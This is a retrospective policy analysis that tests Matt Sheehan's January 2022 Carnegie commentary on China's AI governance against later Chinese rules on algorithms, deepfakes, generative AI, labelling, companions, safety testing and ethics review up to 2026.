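# Matt Sheehan's 2022 commentary "China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored" in hindsight

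## What the commentary claimed in January 2022

In the second half of 2021, several arms of the Chinese government published rules and guidelines for algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). Matt Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, argued that foreigners should read them closely. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank where Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy, published the short commentary on 4 January 2022. It describes three approaches to governing AI, each backed by a different part of the Chinese bureaucracy, and offers cautious guesses about which would prevail and how far the effects would spread.

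Sheehan argued that dismissing any Chinese rules on AI as a fig leaf would lead people to miss changes that mattered for AI development and for national security. He granted that this common reaction was tempting, since China already used AI for mass surveillance. He was writing for non-specialists, as specialists were already paying attention. DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), from a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, carried comments by three of them on the day the first draft rules came out.

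### The three approaches

Chinese ministries compete, often fiercely, to bring their projects to the central leadership's attention. To follow Sheehan's account, readers need to know which ones were competing.

The strongest was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which controls online content. It is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now. Sheehan says in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, that this gives the regulator "a quite direct line to real power".

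On 27 August 2021 the CAC released a draft of thirty articles on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses or ranks what a user sees in a news app, video feed or search engine. Three weeks later, nine bodies, including the CAC, the police ministry and the Party's propaganda department, issued a broader document, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). Sheehan called it a three-year road map. In it, the nine bodies undertook to build, over about three years, a full system for governing online algorithms, with risk monitoring, security assessments, ethics reviews, a filing system and action against violations.

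The second approach came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT also tests and certifies technology, and it entered AI governance through that work. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the e-commerce company JD, named stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns and proposed ways to turn such principles into engineering practice. Sheehan's earlier article for MacroPolo, *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), compared the Chinese framework with one from the consulting firm Deloitte and found that they matched almost exactly.

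Sheehan was impressed by how quickly the next step came. CAICT had opened an evaluation programme in April 2021, and in November, working with a government-sponsored industry alliance, it issued its first "trustworthy AI" certificates, for facial recognition systems. Sheehan thought the tests might advance the science if they were rigorous. If not, they might become "a form of bureaucratic rent seeking", with certificates that mainly benefit whoever sells them. MIIT's own leaders had not yet issued anything on trustworthy AI, and Sheehan suggested watching whether they did.

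The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which handles research policy and had played a large part in the 2017 national AI plan, took what Sheehan called the lightest approach. One of its documents, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), is a code of conduct from an expert committee under the ministry, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee. It contains six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones, including that people must be able to shut an AI system down at any time. It specifies no means of enforcement and no penalties.

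Sheehan also described MOST's call for universities, laboratories and companies to set up their own ethics review committees. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021) was still a draft for comment, but it was stricter than the commentary suggests. It said that institutions working on AI "shall establish" such committees. Officials were to turn important ethical norms into law, and offenders could lose their funding or be permanently banned from government-funded research. An attentive reader in January 2022 could already see that self-supervision might not last.

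The three approaches overlapped from the start. Sheehan noticed that the CAC's road map mentioned trustworthy algorithms and ethics review inside companies, and guessed that the other two camps had asked for these additions. The Chinese original does include an instruction for companies to set up an ethics review system, though DigiChina's English version omits that phrase. The original doesn't show who added it.

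### The recommendation rules, in draft and in final form

Most of the commentary's argument rests on the CAC's rules for recommendation algorithms. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) traces these rules to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance because algorithms were deciding what people read in its news apps. That concern led to the rules' content requirements. Providers must "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting and politically sound material, and must prominently feature content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and trending lists.

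The drafters added many provisions that have little to do with propaganda. Users can turn off recommendations and delete the tags a company uses to profile them. Companies must tell users that they are using an algorithm and publish its basic principles. Sellers may not exploit a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Platforms that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' interests, a provision that followed a public outcry over dangerous conditions for food delivery couriers. Services that can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms in a government registry.

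Sheehan paid most attention to the duty to explain. Article 15 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) lets users who believe an algorithm has had a major influence on their rights or interests demand an explanation and measures to "improve or remedy the situation". Regulators abroad had long debated such a right, and China seemed about to test it on some of the world's largest platforms.

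That wording was out of date by the time the commentary appeared. The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), is dated 31 December 2021 and has a time stamp of 10:02 on 4 January 2022 on the agency's website. *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, confirms the announcement that day. It was then just after 9 p.m. on 3 January in Washington, so the final rules were probably public some hours before the commentary. They took effect on 1 March.

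Some of the changes weakened provisions Sheehan had singled out. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the final text, a provider whose algorithm has a major influence on users must "give an explanation and bear related liability according to the law", but users no longer have the right to demand a remedy. The final text only encourages companies to make their search and ranking rules more transparent and understandable, which the draft had required. It also drops the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags.

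Other changes gave the rules more force. The top fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan and could now be imposed for failure to explain. That is still only about $15,000, a trivial sum for a large platform, but regulators could also order a service to suspend updates. MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator joined the CAC as enforcers, with the CAC still coordinating. The final text also requires companies to carry out "technology ethics review", an idea that came from MOST, although MOST did not sign the binding CAC rule.

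### Eight claims

By this report's count, the commentary makes eight claims that later events could support or undermine. Some are judgements about how things stood in January 2022, some are forecasts, and others are conditional forecasts of the form "if this happens, that could follow".

1. The rules are real regulatory change and not only a fig leaf. This is a judgement, and everything else in the commentary depends on it.
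2. The CAC has the upper hand. Sheehan's judgement was that its approach was the most mature, suited the mood among regulators and came from the agency with the most weight. A forecast that it would stay ahead is implied but never stated.
3. The CAC will need the others. Its rules oblige companies to explain their algorithms, but somebody has to decide what counts as an explanation, and Sheehan's forecast was that the tools or certificates for this were "likely to come from the CAICT". Many practical problems would first surface in the company ethics committees that MOST was promoting.
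4. MOST's reliance on self-supervision could weaken its impact. The forecast rests on a judgement that voluntary ethics was out of step with a government growing steadily more hands-on with technology companies.
5. Rules for self-driving vehicles or medical AI may give a ministry like MIIT the chance to take over. This is a conditional forecast, since it requires regulation to spread from the internet to industry.
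6. If the authorities put the duties to explain into practice, companies could start to experiment with new kinds of disclosure and with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Again the forecast is conditional.
7. If the CAC follows through, the results could inform European arguments over a "right to explanation", and if China succeeds in reining in algorithms, its approach could shape regulation around the world. These are two conditional forecasts, the second much bolder than the first.
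8. Early knowledge of how Chinese institutions test AI could help governments that later find themselves negotiating over autonomous weapons. The condition is that such talks take place. Sheehan conceded that CAICT's certificates were probably not good enough for military decisions.

The commentary's subheading goes further than any of these, saying that the three approaches "will profoundly shape" how algorithms are regulated in China "and around the world". In the text, Sheehan writes that they "could" have a worldwide effect if a condition is met. Anyone who read only the subheading came away with a prediction that his argument does not support.

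The first claim drew criticism within days. *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, said the commentary played down the Communist Party's influence over the industry. The criticism has some merit. Sheehan mentioned mass surveillance at the outset and said that the CAC cared most about the spread of information, but he never asked whether political control was the main purpose of the rules. The 2023 paper more directly calls service to the Party's agenda, information control in particular, the "overriding goal". That does not contradict the first claim, because rules can serve censorship first and still change how companies handle prices, couriers and user profiles. Evidence from later years is needed to judge whether these rules did.

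### What counts as a hit or a miss

It is fair to judge the commentary by what a well-informed analyst could have known on 4 January 2022. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November made chatbots a higher priority for regulators, and it would be unreasonable to fault Sheehan for not predicting this. However, the commentary does not mention the prospect of rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made by AI. Such rules were foreseeable, because a Party document of December 2020 had already called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes together.

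The word "could" is also a problem, because almost nothing can refute a forecast that something could happen. A better test is whether the mechanism Sheehan described operated. The sixth claim would need some evidence that the duty to explain pushed companies into interpretability research. Chinese researchers' publications on the subject after 2022 are not enough, since researchers everywhere were publishing on it.

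A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition was never met. If no regulator enforces a duty to explain, a lack of new research doesn't show what enforcement would have produced. But the boldest claims in the commentary all depend on the authorities following through or succeeding, and if that was never very likely, readers learned less from those claims than they may have thought.

Sheehan has kept writing about the same agencies. His later accounts are well informed, but he has an interest in how his 2022 commentary is judged, so official texts are a better check on it where they exist.

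## Deepfake, chatbot and labelling rules, 2022 to 2026

On 28 January 2022, 24 days after the commentary appeared, the CAC published another set of draft rules, this time on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm. The main worry behind them was deepfakes. Rules on generative AI, labels for AI-made content and AI companions followed between 2023 and 2026. Together, these rules are a good test of Sheehan's judgements that China's rules were real regulatory change and that the CAC had the upper hand.

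### Deepfakes

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) dates official concern about deepfakes to February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from an old television drama and the result went viral. Within two months, legislators had proposed an amendment to the civil code that would ban faking a person's likeness with information technology. In August, the face-swapping app Zao topped Apple's Chinese app store. In November, the CAC and two other bodies required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

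The Party document of December 2020 that paired deepfakes with recommendation algorithms was a long Central Committee outline of legal work through 2025. The CAC dealt with recommendation algorithms in 2021, so deepfakes were the obvious next item. In its explanatory note, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces in Chinese, the CAC gives the Party's instruction as its first reason for the new rules.

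Sheehan's commentary briefly surveyed published documents and did not forecast what the CAC would regulate next. If it had included a sentence about the Party's list, it would have given readers a prediction that came true within the month.

The breadth of the rules was harder to foresee. In May 2020 a report from the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a technology with many commercial uses and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term, though Sheehan could not establish how it got into the draft. The draft also covered much more than face swapping, including "question-and-answer dialogues", ten months before ChatGPT was released.

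The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry completed the final text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English version, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must verify users' real identities, using a phone number or identity card for example, before letting them publish anything. They must put an unobtrusive technical mark on everything the service produces, and add a conspicuous label to output that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person concerned and get that person's consent, but doesn't have to check that the user has done so. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must also file their algorithms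 with the CAC.

Much of the rest controls speech. Providers must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, keep a database of features for identifying "illegal and negative" content, and report what they find. Article 4 requires them to "adhere to the correct political direction", and Article 6 forbids uses that "harm the image of the nation".

The final text narrowed some of the draft's duties. The draft required a prominent label on any text from a chatbot that simulates a person, whether or not it could mislead anyone, and required every provider to file. It also set its own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, while the final text refers to penalties in other laws.

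### ChatGPT and the 2023 measures

On paper, then, China had chatbot rules in force six weeks after ChatGPT's release. The CAC did not think they were enough, for reasons Sheehan set out in his 2023 paper. The drafters had deepfakes in mind, and a label is less useful on text than on a fake video. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also had so many uses that rules designed for one kind of misuse suited them poorly. And the deep synthesis rules applied only to services provided over the internet, so they did not cover generative AI running offline.

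The CAC released new draft rules on 11 April 2023. They required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and the content their systems generated had to be "true and accurate". Probably no developer could have complied, because language models learn from text scraped from millions of websites, much of it wrong, and they sometimes produce fabricated statements, which nobody knew how to prevent. The draft also prohibited training data that infringed intellectual property.

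Objections came quickly from inside China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's later history of Chinese AI policy, scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while technology companies, including the search company Baidu, lobbied in private. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only a month earlier. The timing favoured the critics, because the economy was weak, American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

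The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May, six weeks after publishing the draft. Seven bodies signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Sheehan's 2023 paper, which analyses the draft, came out on the day of the signing. He later added a note that the final version was "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

The final text, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, replaced a duty to guarantee accuracy with a duty to work towards it. Providers must take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, and to make output more accurate and reliable.

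The scope also narrowed from the draft, which covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023, official Chinese text) exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train and test a model without coming under these rules until it released a service.

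PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services Implemented* (2023) notes that Article 21 dropped the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials are to order corrections first. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The duty to uphold "core socialist values" stayed in the rules. Companies won relief from technical standards they could not meet, but not from political ones, which fits the view that information control comes first. Their lobbying is also evidence against the idea that the rules were only for show, because companies have little reason to lobby against rules they expect to ignore.

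### The algorithm registry and the generative AI filing

Sheehan's 2024 paper calls the algorithm registry the "most consequential feature" of the first two sets of rules, but his 2022 commentary doesn't mention it. In December 2022, Sheehan and Du wrote in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that the filing duty had gone "largely unremarked upon". It was easy to overlook because Chinese authorities keep registers of everything from construction projects to published books, and such a filing traditionally creates a record rather than granting permission.

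DigiChina's translation of the final recommendation rules sets out the procedure:

1. A company must file within ten working days of launch if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase.
2. Through a CAC website, it submits its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.
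3. The CAC or its provincial office has thirty working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry.
4. The company displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry, and reports any change within ten working days.

The rules thus tell officials to check whether the papers are complete. They do not make acceptance depend on whether the algorithm is safe.

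The regulator receives much more information than the public, which usually gets a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name each dataset they used to train the algorithm and give its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Companies don't appear to hand over the code.

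The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. One was for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. According to the entry, the algorithm adds a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

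The registry mattered more because the CAC could reuse it. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules, in the version held by the legal archive CYRILLA, requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules and extends the duty to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. The 2023 generative AI measures also relied on the registry. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding, since each new set of rules could add duties to a system that officials and companies already knew how to use.

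The generative AI filing is separate from the algorithm registry, although both are called *beian* in Chinese. According to Sheehan's 2024 paper, the 2023 measures only repeated existing filing duties, but officials began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. At first they judged this through informal exchanges with each company, and in October 2023 a standards body published draft tests. In practice the filing is close to a licence, because a service offered to the public must pass an assessment before launch, whereas the registry records an algorithm soon after launch.

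The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026) reported that 133 services had completed the filing in those two months, bringing the total to 1,245 by 31 October. Apps that call on a model someone else has filed go through a lighter registration with the local CAC office, and 955 had done so by the same date. The announcement gives no figure for applications that officials refused or companies withdrew, so these totals show how widely the procedure applies but not how strict it is.

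### Labels and companions

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan calls the Chinese method "vertical and iterative". Regulators write rules for one group of applications, then issue another set to fill the gaps they find. This can confuse companies but gives officials practice. Sheehan expected the narrow rules to lead to a comprehensive national AI law, and in June 2023 China's cabinet said it would begin preparing one. The government then delayed that plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history, and kept adding to its existing rules.

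The deep synthesis rules required marks and labels but gave little detail about their form. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata that software can read. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels.

*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the companion rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI, and show a reminder of time spent after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider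 must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

These duties have little to do with propaganda, but the same rules also ban content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", a Party term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Within weeks of issuing these rules, the CAC was consulting on another set for digital virtual humans, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026).

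The CAC published the first drafts of all four later sets of rules and is listed first among the signatories of each final text.

| Rules | Draft | In force | Signatories of the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), education ministry, MOST, MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |
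| Labelling | September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |
| Companions | December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator |

This strongly supports Sheehan's judgement that the CAC had the upper hand. He was also right about its priorities, since the rules from 2022 onwards repeatedly use a service's ability to sway public opinion to decide who must file. However, all four sets of rules concern what people see, hear and read through online services. That is the CAC's main area of responsibility, so any observer would have expected it to do well there. Sheehan's doubts were about cars and medicine, and these rules can't show whether he was right to have them.

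### One chatbot under five sets of rules

A company that launches an image-generating chatbot in China must follow several sets of rules, because each new set leaves the earlier ones in force. *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) goes through the rules one by one for such companies.

The recommendation rules apply first, because they have covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms, as well as those that rank content, since March 2022. If the chatbot can sway public opinion, the company must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch. It must also tell users in general terms how the algorithm works.

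The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, require the company to verify who its users are, screen their requests and the resulting pictures, and put a technical mark on every image. A realistic picture of a person needs a conspicuous label if it could mislead people. If the chatbot can generate or alter faces, the company must carry out a security assessment. When a user wants to edit a real person's face, the company must prompt the user to get that person's consent.

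Since August 2023 the company has also been responsible for its training data and, if the service can sway public opinion, has had to complete the generative AI filing before opening to the public. If it builds on a model that another company has filed, it need only register with the local CAC office instead of filing. Either way, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Since September 2025, each image file has also needed a hidden label.

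The companion rules impose no further requirements if the chatbot only answers questions and draws pictures. If the company gives it a personality and offers it as a friend, the company must complete another safety assessment before launch and one more when the chatbot reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The company must also provide a separate mode for minors, with time limits and parental controls.

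A company that follows all five sets of rules has to change its sign-up process, its training data, its image files and quite possibly its launch date. The fines give it little reason to comply. Even under the companion rules, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The generative AI filing gives officials much more leverage, because they can keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing.

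## Testing, ethics review and the contest between ministries, 2022 to 2026

Because officials can block a chatbot's launch, whoever writes the safety test has power over Chinese AI companies. In his commentary, Sheehan expected the tools or certificates for explainable AI to come from CAICT, MIIT's think tank. This was a reasonable guess, because CAICT's experts were working closely with the CAC on AI governance, as Sheehan noted in 2023. But the test for chatbots came from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which the Carnegie Endowment counts among the standards bodies associated with the CAC.

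### The test behind the filing

TC260 followed its October 2023 draft with a technical document in February 2024, then developed that document into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard, usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it isn't binding by itself, but its introduction lists supporting the filing and registration of generative AI services as one of its purposes.

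The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
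| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | 20 |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Regulators elsewhere would recognise many of the risks in the 2024 document. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, makes this point about algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

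An appendix describes how to test the model:

1. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and judge the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with keywords or classification software. In both checks, at least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks.
2. They draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.
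3. They draw at least 300 more from a bank of questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The limit on excessive refusals is tighter, at 15 in 300. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer has to make the model answer political questions acceptably rather than refuse them all.

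The limit on unlawful training data applies to each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset. Before collecting data from a source, the company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection, then filter everything that remains. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers the first four groups in the table, so it includes defamatory posts as well as subversive ones. In its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

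The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, is listed first among the 41 organisations that drafted the standard. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also took part, as did Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had criticised the CAC's draft rules in 2023. Sheehan was right that the CAC would need outside technical help, some of it from MIIT, but he named the wrong MIIT institute, CAICT, which is not on the list.

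Sheehan also expected the help to concern explanations, but this part of his forecast was less accurate. None of the standard's tests checks whether a company can explain why its model gave a particular answer. The closest requirement is that chatbot providers give users summary information about the models and algorithms behind the service.

TC260 has since gone beyond chatbots. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is voluntary guidance on AI risks in general, including the risks that AI could help people make weapons and that humans could lose control of it.

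### What CAICT built

CAICT continued testing, but on a voluntary basis. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies with the AI Industry Alliance, the government-sponsored body behind its 2021 certificates. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that in July 2025 CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for how safely they handled coding tasks. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

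In another test, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6% of cases. CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from one unnamed Chinese model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

Sheehan worried in 2022 that CAICT's certificates might mainly benefit whoever sells them. CAICT has since rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk, so it is doing more than selling approval. But Ding notes that most of the reported results are anonymous, which makes them much less useful to customers. For the 2026 round, companies registered to have their models tested in June and July, with certificates to follow.

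The China AI Industry Alliance also produced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek signed that December. The published list has 17 names, although the Carnegie Endowment counts 16. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, have specialists try to break their models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations, and research the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. The Carnegie Endowment finds these promises substantially similar to those companies from around the world made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The document describes the commitments as "industry self-regulation" and includes no penalties.

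CAICT has more official influence through MIIT's own AI standards committee, whose secretary general, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT. By April 2026 the committee had more than 1,000 member organisations. It had issued 23 standards for the sector and was preparing another 261, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), an article from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee's main subjects included robots, the evaluation of large models and safety governance.

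Sheehan had written that a policy document on trustworthy AI from MIIT's leaders would be "a strong indicator" of momentum behind CAICT's approach. They issued one in April 2026 at the latest, more than four years after the commentary, when MIIT and nine other bodies published rules on AI ethics. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists "controllability and trustworthiness" among the things reviewers must examine, and the rules themselves call for more testing and certification services. The rules were about ethics review, which had been MOST's project.

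### Ethics review becomes compulsory

MOST's approach looked the weakest of the three in January 2022, but it was the first to win the central leadership's backing after the commentary appeared. On 20 March, eleven weeks later, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, based on MOST's draft of July 2021. The document named AI as one of three areas of particular concern, alongside the life sciences and medicine.

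In 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which set detailed, binding requirements. Article 4 requires an organisation working on AI to set up an ethics review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision.

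The April 2026 rules apply this system specifically to AI. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a full translation.

If a company wants to develop software that sets drug doses without a doctor's approval, the project leader first applies to the company's ethics committee, describing the algorithm, data sources, ethical risks and emergency plan. The committee considers factors such as bias, privacy, users' ability to intervene and whether the developers use effective means to make the system explainable. It generally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

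If the company has no committee, or has one that can't do the review, it must use a service centre, a specialised body that local authorities or ministries can set up to review other organisations' projects.

Software that sets doses on its own would also need a second review by government-appointed experts. Officials require this "expert re-examination" for three kinds of project: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. The committee must generally review approved projects again at least every six months. A service centre may handle either review of a project, but not both.

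Most public chatbots can probably avoid the second review. Under Article 26, expert re-examination "may no longer be required" if a project is already covered by the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and officials check ethical compliance under those rules. The CAC's filing therefore takes precedence for consumer services, even though the CAC is eighth on the list of issuing bodies. The exemption doesn't cover the first review, by the company's own committee.

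The other big change was that MIIT took over responsibility for AI ethics from MOST. In 2023 MOST was the lead issuer and alone published the list of projects needing a second review. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists MIIT first among the 2026 issuers and MOST fourth. MOST still coordinates the supervision of science ethics in general, and the two ministries now maintain the list of risky projects together. MOST's role in AI ethics shrank, though Sheehan had thought in 2023 that its role might grow as regulators turned to the underlying technology.

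Claim 4, that reliance on self-supervision could weaken MOST's impact, was partly right. Sheehan was right that voluntary ethics didn't suit the government. But the government made MOST's idea compulsory, which gave the idea far more impact than he expected. The government then gave another ministry the lead, so MOST had less control over the result.

Companies still do much of the supervising themselves. They appoint and pay their committees, and the 2026 rules rely on other laws for penalties. Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's regulation of the most advanced AI relies mostly on researchers to act ethically and report problems promptly to the government.

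The system is also very new. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a trial that MIIT ran in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Its targets included more than five new standards and at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects in each participating province, a modest number for six months. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin mentioned the cities' work at a press conference in August.

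Sheehan also predicted, as part of claim 3, that many practical problems with trustworthy AI would first surface in company ethics committees. The law now assigns such problems, including explainability, to these committees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committees are finding them, because the committees report to a government platform rather than to the public.

### Cars and medicine

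Claim 5 was that rules for self-driving vehicles or medical AI might allow a ministry like MIIT to "seize the regulatory reins". MIIT already regulated self-driving cars. In July 2021, five months before the commentary, it had issued its own policy on which "intelligent connected vehicles" could be sold. The policy required carmakers to get approval before adding automated driving functions through a software update.

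MIIT continued to lead on how cars drive, although the CAC had led the August 2021 rules on the data they collect. In November 2023, MIIT opened a pilot for more highly automated cars with the police, housing and transport ministries. In February 2025, it and the market regulator tightened the rules on driver assistance and software updates. That September, MIIT published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems.

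A third agency, the National Medical Products Administration, oversees medical AI. It regulates drugs and medical devices, and it treats software that helps doctors make diagnoses as a medical device. It issued rules for classifying such software in July 2021, and in March 2022 its evaluation centre published guidelines for reviewing AI devices.

The condition in claim 5 was therefore met, and the CAC did not take charge of AI in cars or medical devices. That supports Sheehan's view of the CAC as mainly an internet regulator. But the regulators that did take charge extended their long-standing authority over these products to AI rather than seizing power. The CAC also had some involvement in medicine, since TC260's chatbot standard requires extra protection when a service offers medical information or psychological counselling.

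MIIT gained more in AI ethics, a field Sheehan had not connected with it. It leads on the ethics of AI research in universities, hospitals and companies, well beyond its traditional responsibility for industry.

### The economic planners and the missing AI law

The commentary doesn't mention the NDRC, the economic planning agency. There was little reason to, since the NDRC was not among the nine bodies behind the 2021 road map for governing algorithms. Its rise began in 2023, amid economic worries that helped soften the generative AI measures. The NDRC signed those measures second, after the CAC.

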